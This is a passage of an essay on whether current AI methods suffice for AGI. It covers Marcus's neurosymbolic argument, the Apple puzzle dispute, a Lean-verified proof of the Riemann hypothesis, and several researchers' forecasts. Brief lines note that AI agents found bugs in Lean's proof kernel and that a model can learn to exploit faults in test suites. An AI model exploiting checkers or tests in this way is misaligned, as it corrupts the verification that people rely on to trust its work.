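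Invention will be harder to test fairly than puzzle-solving. The earlier tests were persuasive because untrained people could solve the puzzles in minutes while the best models failed. Most people rarely have an original idea, so the designers will have to find tasks in which ordinary people reliably come up with one.

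## Marcus's case for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning

Gary Marcus's main objection to neural networks dates from the late 1990s, more than twenty years before ChatGPT. He argued that a network generalizes well within the range of its training examples but does not reliably learn rules over variables, meaning rules that hold for any input. For example, someone who knows the rule "the output is the same as the input" can repeat a word they have never heard before. Marcus thinks this weakness also explains why language models invent facts and reason unreliably, and he proposes to fix it by combining networks with explicit symbols.

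### A network that cannot copy odd numbers

Marcus's standard example, which he discusses in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), is a small network that receives a binary number, one digit per input, and has to output the same number. Every number in the training set is even and so ends in 0.

| Stage | Input | Most people's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0010 | 0010 | 0010 |
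| Training | 1100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| Test | 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The arithmetic of training explains the failure. In the simplest version of the network, the output for the last digit is

$$y=\sigma(b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3+w_4x_4),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the input digits, and training adjusts the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$. Each example changes $w_i$ by $\eta(t-y)x_i$, where $t$ is the correct digit and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In training, the last input is always 0, so $w_4$ keeps its random starting value. The correct last digit is also always 0, so $b$ keeps falling. If training ends with $b$ at −4 and $w_4$ at 0.1, the input 0001 gives σ(−3.9), or about 0.02, and the network outputs 0000. Learning to copy the other three digits has no effect on the fourth.

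"Copy the number" and "always end in 0" fit the training examples equally well, so the network's answer is consistent with its data. Marcus argues that people prefer the general rule, and he has evidence that they do so very early in life. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The infants then listened longer to syllables in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to syllables in the old one. All the test syllables were new to them, so they must have learned something about the pattern itself.

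A designer can fix the copying network by using the same weights at every position. Marcus would say that this builds the rule in. But transformers share weights across positions, and they learn some rules of this kind just by predicting text. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, even in a random sequence. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a transformer trained on many small invented languages could combine newly defined words about as well as people, though it failed when the answer had to be longer than any in its training data. Networks can therefore learn rules over variables, and the dispute is now about how reliably they follow those rules.

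Marcus explains invented facts in a similar way. A database ties each value to one individual, as in birthplace(Ada Lovelace) = London. A network stores facts about many people in the same parameters, so it may attribute to one person a detail that merely fits similar people. For example, one model produced a biography of Marcus that mentioned a pet chicken named Henrietta, which he does not have.

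### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Apple researchers Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The same procedure works for any number of disks.

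On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did about as well as reasoning models. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but past a certain size both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the correct procedure in the prompt didn't help much.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus took this as more evidence of a problem he had described almost three decades before. He also cited his earlier discussion with the computer scientist Ernest Davis of a test in which models did very badly on mathematics problems. Researchers had given the models the problems within six hours of a contest, too soon for developers to have trained on them. That evidence was soon out of date, because within months language models reached gold-medal standard on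 the new problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came from Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as a co-author and later said it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. It correctly pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles have no solution, so models had lost marks for not solving them. It also blamed limits on answer length, but these explain only part of the failure. At about ten tokens a move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi solution fits within Apple's 64,000-token limit, though with little room for working, and the models had already failed at ten disks.

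Lawsen also found that models could write a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle. This suggests that they have learned the procedure and have trouble only carrying it out thousands of times. But the procedure appears in many programming textbooks, and the interpreter that would run the program is a symbolic system, so Marcus can also cite the result in support of his case.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, to complete all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk puzzle without an error. For each move, their software gave the model the procedure and the current position, then asked repeatedly until one answer had come up sufficiently more often than any other. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 was a more demanding result, because the model had to discover the rules of each game as well as follow them.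 The best systems can now solve long puzzles, but they rely on code or surrounding software to keep track of what has happened, which is roughly what Marcus recommends.

### What Marcus would build

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus called for hybrid systems with a large store of knowledge, a reasoning engine and a model of the situation that the system updates as events unfold. Suppose someone asks such a system whether Ada Lovelace could have telephoned Charles Darwin:

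1. A neural network turns the question into a symbolic query.
2. A database returns the facts that Lovelace died in 1852 and that the telephone dates from 1876.
3. The reasoning engine applies a general rule that nobody can use an invention that appeared after their death.
4. The network puts the answer, "no", into a sentence.

If the database had no date for Lovelace's death, the engine would report that it couldn't answer, whereas a network alone might guess. But the network can still misread the question, and somebody has to supply the rule. Cyc, a project that began entering everyday knowledge by hand in 1984, continued this work for decades without coming close to general intelligence. Sutton warns against this kind of effort in "The Bitter Lesson".

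Hybrid systems can work very well on narrow tasks. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomed a study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues, who had a simulated robot solve the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. Their hybrid, in which a symbolic planner chose the moves and a neural network carried them out, succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best vision-language-action model. With four blocks, which none of the systems had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the vision-language-action models never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy in training. Marcus acknowledged that it was built for one purpose and said he would like a general system that determines what a task needs.

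### How a model and Lean produce a proof

Mathematics already has the symbolic components that Marcus wants. Lean, a programming language from 2013, lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its library, Mathlib, holds more than two million lines of mathematics that volunteers have written and checked. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

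Here is a small theorem in Lean, which says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Int)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = k + k) (hb : ∃ m, b = m + m) :
    ∃ r, a + b = r + r := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if $a$ is twice some number $k$ and $b$ is twice some number $m$, then there is a number $r$ that is half their sum. The next two lines name $k$ and $m$. The last line gives $k+m$ as the value of $r$ and uses "omega", a procedure for integer arithmetic, to confirm it.

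A language model might first propose $r=k$. Lean would have to show that $a+b=k+k$, which is false when $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 4, so it rejects the proof and returns an error message with the step it could not complete. The model uses the message to propose $k+m$ instead, which Lean accepts. The procedure "omega" also has to produce a full low-level proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. A mistake by the model or "omega" can waste time, but a sound kernel won't accept a false theorem.

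For a long proof, the model breaks the theorem into smaller results, or lemmas, proves them one by one and builds on those that Lean has accepted. Errors therefore don't build up in the way LeCun described. The variables and rules are fully explicit, as Marcus wants, but the language model decides which lemmas to try and how to prove them. Developers also reward the model during training for proofs that Lean accepts.

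### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, but it is equivalent to a statement about how closely a simple formula predicts the number of primes:

$$\left|\pi(x)-\int_2^x\frac{dt}{\ln t}\right|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $C$ is a constant. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula is off by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of $x$.

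On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), more than eight times the two million that Marcus gives for Mathlib. Alpöge released no conventional paper. Written versions ran to over 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

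Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within about a day of the release:

1. Is the formal statement the right one? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had examined. Buzzard shows how easily this can go wrong with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.
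2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker? Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

The last question had become more pressing in 2026, because AI agents had turned out to be very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under close supervision from the programmer Joachim Breitner. A checker written by Claude thus helped to check Claude's work on the Riemann proof, but checkers by other programmers also accepted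 the proof.

Without such checking, nobody could have trusted a proof of this length. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files, or modules. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be about one in $10^{76}$. An expert who read Alpöge's outline of the argument told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." The case supports Marcus on the value of symbolic checking about as strongly as any single case could.

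### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Alpöge, which says that he and Claude both played important parts. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis using Sergei Stepanov's method. That method relies on multiplicity, meaning that an equation can have the same solution several times over, and it is hard to find anything similar for whole numbers. Alpöge had a plan for combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem.

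This led them to chains of theta lifts, operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when $X$ is a million. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Outsiders can't divide the credit much more precisely, because Anthropic hasn't released the full logs. Kakaes, who writes *Transformation*, thought that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have needed its human expert. The work took months, whereas most of the results OpenAI released that October came from a single prompt, according to Torres.

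Those other results weaken the argument from human guidance. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, Neuroskeptic (2026) points to serious proofs that AI agents produced in late November without human input, and concludes that AI can now do top-level mathematics alone. Earlier in the year, Claude also produced a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. According to Anthropic, the result was a by-product of a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis, and Claude recommended that a human number theorist check it. Marcus may be right that no AI could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone in November 2026, but that is weak evidence about what the next model will need.

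### Whether the ability extends beyond mathematics

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it brings AGI closer. He argues that the proof depended on Alpöge's talent, on Lean, and on a library that hundreds or thousands of people had built over many years, and that medicine, business and robotics have nothing equivalent. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a special-purpose feat of brute force that led to little else.

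The comparison fits Lean better than it fits Claude. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about the law. Brute force may still have played a large part. Neuroskeptic notes that although experts have called the proof brilliantly creative, nobody knows how many failed strategies came before it.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Even so, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that models might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and yet struggle to plan a wedding.

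Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, is quoted by Mowshowitz as expecting the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test". Like Marcus, Yudkowsky expects progress to be fastest where results can be checked, but he thinks this covers a great deal, including improving AI. A test needn't be as exact as Lean to be useful. Software engineers rely on test suites that miss some bugs, and chemists rely on measurements with some error, though a model can learn to exploit the faults in either.

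There is also evidence that models can reason well in mathematics before any symbolic program checks the result. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and only about 45% came with Lean code. According to Xena, by November 12 OpenAI had retracted three of the roughly 400 without it, or under 1%, because of a sign error. Mathematicians can't have read them all carefully in five weeks, and OpenAI may have used other checks before publishing. Still, if networks were as bad at following rules as Marcus's older examples suggest, errors should have turned up quickly in far more of these papers.

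Whether Marcus is right depends partly on what "neurosymbolic" means. If it covers any language model that runs code or consults a checker, then every coding agent is neurosymbolic and Marcus has largely won the argument. But under that definition he is making only the moderate claim, which is compatible with companies continuing to build on language models and giving them better tools. The strong claim is that symbols must provide a different foundation for the system. In the Riemann proof, people wrote the checker's basic rules and most of the library, but a neural network wrote the 17.4 million lines of symbols.

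### Work that no program can check

The best test of Marcus's position would be work that no program like Lean can check. Language models have had some good results there. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Google researchers, actors played patients in text consultations with either a doctor or AMIE, a language model trained for medical conversation. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate. Text chat probably put the doctors at a disadvantage, since most of them normally see and examine patients.

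OpenAI's GDPval test covers a wider range of work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons in September 2025, and by that December GPT-5.2 did so in 71%. No symbolic checker approved the models' reports and spreadsheets before the professionals saw them. But the tasks came with clear instructions and all the necessary files, which real jobs often lack.

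Marcus's case is stronger for less tidy work, such as the office tasks from Epoch AI on which every model fell short. In biology and neuroscience, as Neuroskeptic points out, researchers need data and are rarely held up by a missing proof. They can never be completely certain of the data they get. It may take years for an experiment to show that a model's hypothesis about a brain disease was wrong.

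## Hassabis and the view that one or two breakthroughs are missing

Demis Hassabis agrees with the sceptics about much of what language models can't yet do, but he still expects large models to be part of AGI. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he said AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He was unsure whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but if pushed, he would bet that it wouldn't.

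He was much surer that "large foundation models" (big pretrained networks such as Gemini) would be central to the final system. He named LeCun as someone he disagreed with, and said the only open question was whether such models are "a key component or the only component", either of which would contradict the strong claim.

Hassabis also disagrees with Sutton, although DeepMind became known for the kind of learning from experience that Sutton recommends. In a talk at Stanford, transcribed by McDowell (2026), he said the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers learned language from the internet without acting in the world. He suspects that language carries more information about the world than linguists thought. The people who rate a model's answers add a little more of this information, since they live in the world.

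### The gaps on his list

The first breakthrough Hassabis thinks may be missing is continual learning. When he spoke to Kantrowitz, Google had just released Personal Intelligence, a feature that gives Gemini access to a user's own data. Hassabis said he wanted something deeper that changes the model itself over time. He thinks the best earlier work on this was in DeepMind's game-playing programs, but he doesn't know whether those techniques will carry over to the real world. So far, researchers have shown lasting learning in language models only in short tests.

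Hassabis would rather have a system that remembers what matters than one with an ever longer context. He also points out that people spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years, while AI systems plan only over short periods. Like LeCun, he thinks the remedy is a world model. He counts Google's video generator Veo as a step towards one because it has learned roughly how liquids and objects behave, but LeCun rejects video generation as a way to build a world model.

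Hassabis also complains that current systems are inconsistent. Mathrubhumi (2026) quotes him saying in February that systems able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad "sometimes still make mistakes on elementary maths". The need for a new idea is less obvious for this gap than for the others, because ordinary training has already greatly reduced failure rates, as METR's time horizons show.

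The last gap is invention, which Hassabis's definition of AGI requires in both art and science. In art, a system should be able to found a new genre instead of imitating old ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet his standard for science because Riemann supplied the conjecture, but some of the ideas Claude contributed to the proof make the gap look smaller than it did in January.

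### A model that knows only the physics of 1911

Hassabis proposed a test of invention at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Today's systems would fail, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*.

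The model would have plenty to work with. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that the closest point of Mercury's orbit to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. What nobody had was the equation that connects curvature to matter:

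$$R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac{1}{2}R\,g_{\mu\nu}=\frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy present. For a planet, the equation implies an extra shift on each orbit of

$$\Delta\phi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

where $M$ is the Sun's mass, $a$ is the size of the orbit and $e$ is how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds an orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, which gives the missing 43 arcseconds.

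A program could therefore check part of a model's answer against data from before 1911, and models do well on problems that can be checked this way. Einstein's decision that gravity needed a new theory, and that curved geometry was the place to look, is harder to test. A prompt that asked for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity would already supply much of that decision.

The result would also be hard to interpret. A 1911 model might fail because it had read too little. Ranke-4B, which researchers at the University of Zurich trained on historical documents up to 1913, learned from about 80 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 450 times as many. A 1911 model might also pass because somebody overlooked a modern preface in a scanned book. And nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity, so the test measures only the top of the human range.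 Hassabis's definition of AGI includes that level of ability, which is one reason he thinks more is missing than people with less demanding definitions do.

### From ten years to two

Hassabis's forecasts became much shorter during 2026, though they had lengthened the year before.

| Date | Forecast | Implied years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
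| February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The February figure comes from IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026), and the May figure from the Stanford talk. The October figure comes from a Wall Street Journal interview in which he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as reported in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). It brings his estimate roughly back to what it was in January 2025.

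According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis also said on stage at Davos that he stood by an earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. That estimate is hard to reconcile with "five to ten years". 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents, but adds that he admits to using a more urgent tone so that governments and economists will take AGI seriously.

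Neither Kanchwala nor the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reports him saying in October whether AGI still needs a breakthrough. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as obstacles, according to 24matins, although 澎湃新闻 reports that he called computing power the biggest bottleneck that month. At Stanford he said the leading laboratories could see "what extra things are needed" and were working on them, which sounds more like completing known tasks than waiting for a discovery.

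The difference between one missing breakthrough and two matters for the forecast, because the timing of discoveries is hard to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that breakthroughs of the right kind arrive at random about once every three years. The chance of at least one in the next three years is $1-e^{-1}$, or 63%, but the chance of at least two is only $1-2e^{-1}$, or 26%. If AI doubled the pace of research, these would rise to 86% and 59%. A forecast of two to three years is fairly reasonable if one breakthrough is missing, but if two are missing, it depends on research speeding up considerably.

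Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on August 5 to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the development of Gemini, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Hassabis was still chair in mid-October, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

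### Sutskever and Karpathy

Ilya Sutskever also expects new ideas to matter more than scale. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said another age of research was beginning. Pretraining gave companies a reliable way to improve models by adding data and computation, but the data is running out.

Hassabis lists several missing abilities, while Sutskever emphasises one underlying fault, which is that models generalize much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. If he is right, one discovery about generalization might provide several of the abilities Hassabis lists. Sutskever thought a system that learns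 as well as a person was five to 20 years away. He later wrote that scaling would not stall in the meantime, but that something important would still be missing. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and disclosed almost nothing about its ideas, so outsiders can't judge them.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. The shortcomings he listed overlap with Hassabis's list. He said agents lacked continual learning, couldn't use a computer well and weren't intelligent enough. He considered these problems difficult but solvable, and based his estimate on his experience of how long such problems take. Unlike Sutton, he defends pretraining, which he calls "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the knowledge that animals inherit. But he thinks models memorise too much, and would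 like to remove most of their knowledge while keeping a small "cognitive core" that can solve problems.

Some of Karpathy's evidence was soon out of date. He had found coding agents of little use for building nanochat, a small chatbot whose code was unlike most code online. By January 2026 he said agents wrote about 80% of his code. This is more relevant to his view of what agents can do now than to his complaint that they don't learn from one day to the next.

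### The case that present methods suffice

Dario Amodei thinks developers may already have what they need. At Davos he described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next models, which are better at both. Some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code themselves. He acknowledged that making chips and training models takes time that AI can't easily shorten, but found it hard to see how the process could take longer than a few years.

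He answered the list of gaps more fully in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He said that a model with a context of a million tokens can already absorb what a person would need days or weeks to read, so a broadly trained model might do most jobs without continual learning. He also expected researchers to make progress on continual learning within a year or two. Since 2017 he has argued that a few things drive progress, chiefly computation, plenty of varied data and a training objective that keeps working at scale, and that clever new methods matter much less.

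Hassabis replied at Davos that the self-improvement loop should work in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the results, but that it is less certain to work elsewhere. A prediction in chemistry may need an experiment to test it, and robotics involves hardware, which slows the loop. He suggested that closing the loop in some fields might require AGI in the first place. But he also said that world models and continual learning will be needed "if self-improvement doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its own", so he accepts that Amodei could be right.

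Hassabis and Amodei disagree less than they seem to, because the models in Amodei's loop could discover a better training method than today's. If a language model invented a good method for continual learning in 2027, AGI would have needed a new idea, as Hassabis expects, and would have arrived about as quickly as Amodei expects. Sutskever's age of research could then be very short.

### What the expert surveys asked

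In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Just over half of the respondents were in North America, and about two-thirds worked in academia, so the people training the largest models were a small minority. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether reinforcement learning on written reasoning, then very new, counted as a current approach.

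For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when, not how, AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Without that assumption, neither median could be earlier.

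This bar is lower than Hassabis's because it requires neither Einstein's level of ability nor a robot. The panel still expected AI to reach it about 20 years after his date for AGI, so a stricter definition can't explain the disagreement. The word "every" may account for some of the difference, because a single occupation that AI was slow to master would delay the date. The panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results, but its caution is a useful check on forecasts from people who run AI companies.

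### Whether reasoning models were already a breakthrough

Nobody in this debate has said precisely what a breakthrough is. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that there was still plenty of room to improve pretraining, later training and "thinking", by which he meant models that reason before answering. He listed these among "the techniques we already know about", so reasoning models don't count towards his one or two missing breakthroughs.

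Breakthroughs would be easy to count. A breakthrough can reasonably be defined as an idea that produces an ability that more of the old method would not have produced at any affordable cost. Years of scaling barely raised language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1, and then o3 did well by reasoning at length. By that definition, reasoning at length was a breakthrough made within a language model.

A stricter definition of a breakthrough would exclude it, because both of its parts were old. Researchers had been asking models to reason step by step since 2022, and reinforcement learning dates back decades. But the same definition would exclude the transformer, which was built from a mechanism called attention that translation systems already used, and few people would deny that the transformer was a breakthrough.

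Everyone could claim to have been right by choosing a suitable definition of "breakthrough", so it would be better to agree on one before the next advance. To test continual learning, a company could give a model a job for six months and compare its improvement with a new employee's. If the model improved as much as the person using only saved notes and a long context, Amodei would be right that the present method is enough. If it needed a new way to update its parameters during use without erasing what it knew, that would be the kind of breakthrough Hassabis described at Davos.

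## How the dated predictions have turned out

Forecasts are easy to redefine afterwards, so scoring one fairly requires its original wording and date, a deadline or a clear test, and a result. A forecast with neither a deadline nor a clear test is too vague to score, though a prediction that something will never happen doesn't need a deadline. A forecast that isn't due yet is still open.

### The object on the table

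In January 2022 LeCun told Fridman that a machine could never learn some things from text, such as that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Everybody knows this, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains it. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for #258*, he said that even a "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn about this".

That prediction failed within about a year. The first version of ChatGPT ran on a model trained only on text, and it could predict what would happen to the object. A network can apparently infer the rule from many passages about cups on trays and luggage on carts, even if no sentence states it.

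When Fridman interviewed him again in March 2024, LeCun said there were probably more complex situations that a language model had never encountered and might not be able to judge, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. He may be right, but without a specific situation the claim is too vague to score.

### LeCun's moving deadline

Autoregressive language models produce each token from the ones before it. In a lecture at Northeastern University in May 2023, LeCun said that in five years "no one in their right mind will use them", according to an attendee's notes (bitdribble, 2023, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern*). The leading models of December 2026 are still autoregressive, so the prediction will come true only if people abandon such models by May 2028.

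The notes also mention that a planner or a chain of thought could solve the problem. Today's models write out a chain of thought, so LeCun could claim that the models he meant are already out of use, but he hasn't. At Davos in January 2025 he dismissed such additions to LLMs as "warts".

He also said there that a new paradigm for AI would emerge "within the next three to five years" (World Economic Forum, *Debating Technology*). This moved his deadline to 2028–2030 and made the prediction much easier to meet, because a new paradigm can emerge while nearly everyone keeps using the old one. Someone could argue that H-JEPA already qualifies.

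According to Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, LeCun argued at the 2023 event that a few thousand paid raters could never correct a model across all human knowledge, and that the work would take millions of vetted volunteers. He set no deadline, but developments since then have counted against his claim. Developers now get much of their training signal from automatic checks, and no company has recruited millions of volunteers.

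Yann LeCun's latest forecast is that the industry will recognise the paradigm shift by early 2027. The wording comes from the host's description of a May 2026 podcast, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). Nobody has said what would count as recognition. Either side could claim to have been right, because investors have put billions into world models while the largest companies still build on language models. According to a machine-written summary of the same interview, Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he also made a promise that is easier to check, that world models would be demonstrated in robotics, industrial process control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months, or between May and November 2027.

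LeCun also predicted, in June 2026, that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices or cut costs, or there would be "a big bubble explosion", according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). The prediction has no date and allows three outcomes, so it would be very hard to get wrong.

### Marcus's wall and his predictions for GPT-4

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. Its main evidence, quoted in a forum comment by kromem, was that scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus set no date, and his title can be read in two ways. He was wrong if he meant that models would stop getting better at reasoning, but he has a good case if he meant that pretraining alone would bring smaller and smaller gains, since years of it barely moved scores on ARC-AGI-1.

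In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus counts the essay as a success, partly because industry insiders said in late 2024 that scaling was yielding diminishing returns. He also notes that the phrase "hitting a wall" had spread to CNN and the Wall Street Journal, but this shows only how popular the idea was.

His predictions for GPT-4 are much easier to score, because they concern a single model. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022, he correctly predicted that it would make stupid errors that were hard to foresee, reason unreliably, often invent facts, and remain difficult to align with human values. He was also right that it would not be AGI, and that on its own it couldn't reliably drive a car or guide a versatile household robot.

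His claim that developers couldn't reliably connect a model's output to other programs was true only for a while. In OpenAI's own tests, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 followed complex output formats less than 40% of the time, but by August 2024 a newer model with a built-in constraint on its output did so every time.

The last of the seven predictions has a much longer horizon. Marcus expected the field to move within a decade from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques, and he expected historians in 2043 to conclude that it had overemphasised language models at first. The first half is well on the way to coming true, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, harnesses and proof checkers. In the same passage he made the moderate claim, allowing that language models might be part of the eventual solution.

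Marcus reissued the list almost word for word for GPT-5, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, and wrote that he had been "right on the money" the first time. The list was less accurate for GPT-5, because coding agents built on that model fed its output straight into other programs.

### The yearly lists

At the end of 2024, Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. A year later, Marcus reported that 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones had come true. That is a good record, but in nine of the 17 Marcus predicted that something "will continue", such as copyright lawsuits, high power consumption or reasoning mistakes, so predicting no change would also have scored well.

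His low-confidence predictions are more informative. He suggested that models would get very good at tasks for which developers could create high-quality synthetic data, and only slightly better at everything else. This describes the next two years well, since the largest gains came in mathematics and code. He also thought there might be a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

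His financial forecasts did worse. He predicted with medium confidence that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's roughly tripled, to $500 billion. He had already admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024. In December 2025 he said people would remember that year as the peak of the bubble, but he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so almost no share price could prove him wrong.

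For 2026, he predicted that domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product" and that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would increase. Both have held. He also ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027.

### Tests for Musk and a bet with Brundage

In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and named five things that AI would not be able to do by then:

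- follow a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
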